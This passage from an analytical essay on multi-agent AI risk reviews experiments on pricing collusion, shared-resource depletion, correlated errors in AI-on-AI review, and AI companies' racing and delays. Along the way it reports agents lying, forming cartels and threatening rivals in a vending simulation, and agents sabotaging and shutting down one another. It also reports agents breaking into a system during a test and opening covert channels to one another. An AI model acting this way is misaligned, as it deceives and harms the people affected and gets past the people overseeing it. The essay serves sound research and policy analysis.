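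About 24 per cent of the agents objected. They checked the false proofs, warned the others, refused to take part, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks. More agents objected than cheated, but the cheating continued because the objectors could not remove a proof or close the loophole. This is a structural failure as well as an alignment failure, since the library's rules also allowed one bad result to spread. Better models would have helped, and so would giving agents a way to delete false proofs.

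The agents in both experiments were on the same side and gained nothing by beating one another, so the results provide little evidence about the competitive pressure to go faster that drives the Production Web.

### Prices, fish and shared mistakes

Economics provides the clearest example of loyal systems doing harm together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two competing firms. A simple learning program set each firm's prices, trying different ones and learning which earned the most over time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. In the main version, ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly would have charged about 1.92. The programs learned to charge prices high enough to earn the firms roughly 85 per cent of the extra profit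 a monopoly would make over ordinary competition.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, and then both gradually returned to the high one. Each program did what its owner wanted, so training it to serve the owner better would not have helped the customers, who paid the higher prices. This is a structural failure in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, though a limited one. The market never changed, the programs needed an enormous number of practice rounds, and the firms did well, unlike the shareholders in Critch's story.

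Something similar happened in the simulated vending-machine business that developers use to test new models. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model. A developer can therefore fix the problem in its own model, but Critch asked whether it will do so if its customers prefer higher profits.

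*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found a different kind of failure, in which AI agents used up a resource they shared. In one scenario, five copies of a language model fished in the same lake for twelve simulated months. The lake began with 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to a maximum of 100 tons. Together they could take 50 tons a month indefinitely, and they could talk to each other about how to share the catch. Two similar scenarios involved a shared pasture and pollution. Across all three, even the best of the fifteen models tested kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, and most did much worse.

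The agents did better when a prompt made each one consider what would happen if they all fished as it planned to. The payoffs stayed the same, so poor reasoning was part of the problem. This somewhat supports Kosoy's expectation that capable aligned systems will learn to cooperate. The models were also far weaker than those of 2026. Still, every agent was a copy of the same model, and cooperation should be harder between systems from rival companies.

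Copies have their own disadvantage, since they make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from three wrong options, they would have agreed only 33 per cent of the time. The overlap was greatest between the largest and most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

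This weakens a common safeguard, in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of dangerous errors. If they miss errors independently, together they miss only 1 per cent. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5 per cent, five times as many, even though each reviewer is as good as before. The failure comes from too little variety between the reviewers, not from bad motives or competition. The correlated failure in Christiano's 2019 essay could happen in this way without any influence-seeking.

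Loyal agents can also fight one another. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same software and told each to convert it to a different programming language. Many of them tried to shut the others down, and some sabotaged the others' work with increasingly aggressive programs. The conflicting orders came from people, as they would in a multi/multi world. But very few users who ask for a conversion want their agent to attack other agents to finish it, so Christiano could fairly call these agents misaligned.

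Real incidents are harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Some justified carrying on by noting that their peers were doing it. Anderson concluded that making each agent safe does not make the group safe. He also cautioned that these agents were not individually acceptable to begin with. An agent would probably not have found the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and reduced the models' tendency to refuse.

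### Slowing down in a race

Critch's argument also concerns the companies that build AI, whose behaviour can be observed directly. Anthropic is a useful case because it has said more than most about the danger of racing. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks wrote his paper, cited that decision in a public statement in November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO").

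The check-in game would predict this decision, since the promise did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals did. But the decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic gave up a promise about a future situation rather than continuing work on a model that the promise required it to stop. A company might also drop such a promise because it no longer believes that pausing alone would make anyone safer.

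Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. It is continuing smaller-scale research.

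The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the delay in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026). It estimated that the company's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay.

This example, which is not the forecasters' own, shows one way a long delay can have such a small effect. Suppose one company would build a dangerous system on day 100 and its closest rival on day 103.

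| Who delays by 42 days | First company | Rival | First dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 100 | Day 103 | Day 100 |
| First company only | Day 142 | Day 103 | Day 103 |
| Both | Day 142 | Day 145 | Day 142 |

If the first company delays alone, the world gains three days and the company falls 39 days behind its rival. If both delay, the world gains all 42 days and the first company keeps its lead. With five close competitors instead of two, all five would have to delay.

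The delay counts against the most extreme version of Critch's race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, equally capable teams end up taking no precautions, whereas Anthropic made a real sacrifice without an accident or a legal order forcing it to. Companies evidently have some freedom to be careful. But the forecasters' estimate supports Critch's claim that one careful participant would change little. That estimate could prove too low if rivals follow Anthropic's example, but on 5 December 2026, five days after the announcement, it was too early to tell whether they would.

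Shulman's expectation is harder to test with this case because he relied on governments rather than companies. No government has yet received a warning of imminent catastrophe from an AI it had good reason to believe. The developers are now in the period when he thought coordination would be hardest. They are few enough to negotiate, but Anthropic's delay was one company's decision rather than an agreement. A delay of even a few weeks would be better evidence for his view if the American and Chinese governments both required it and could both verify it.
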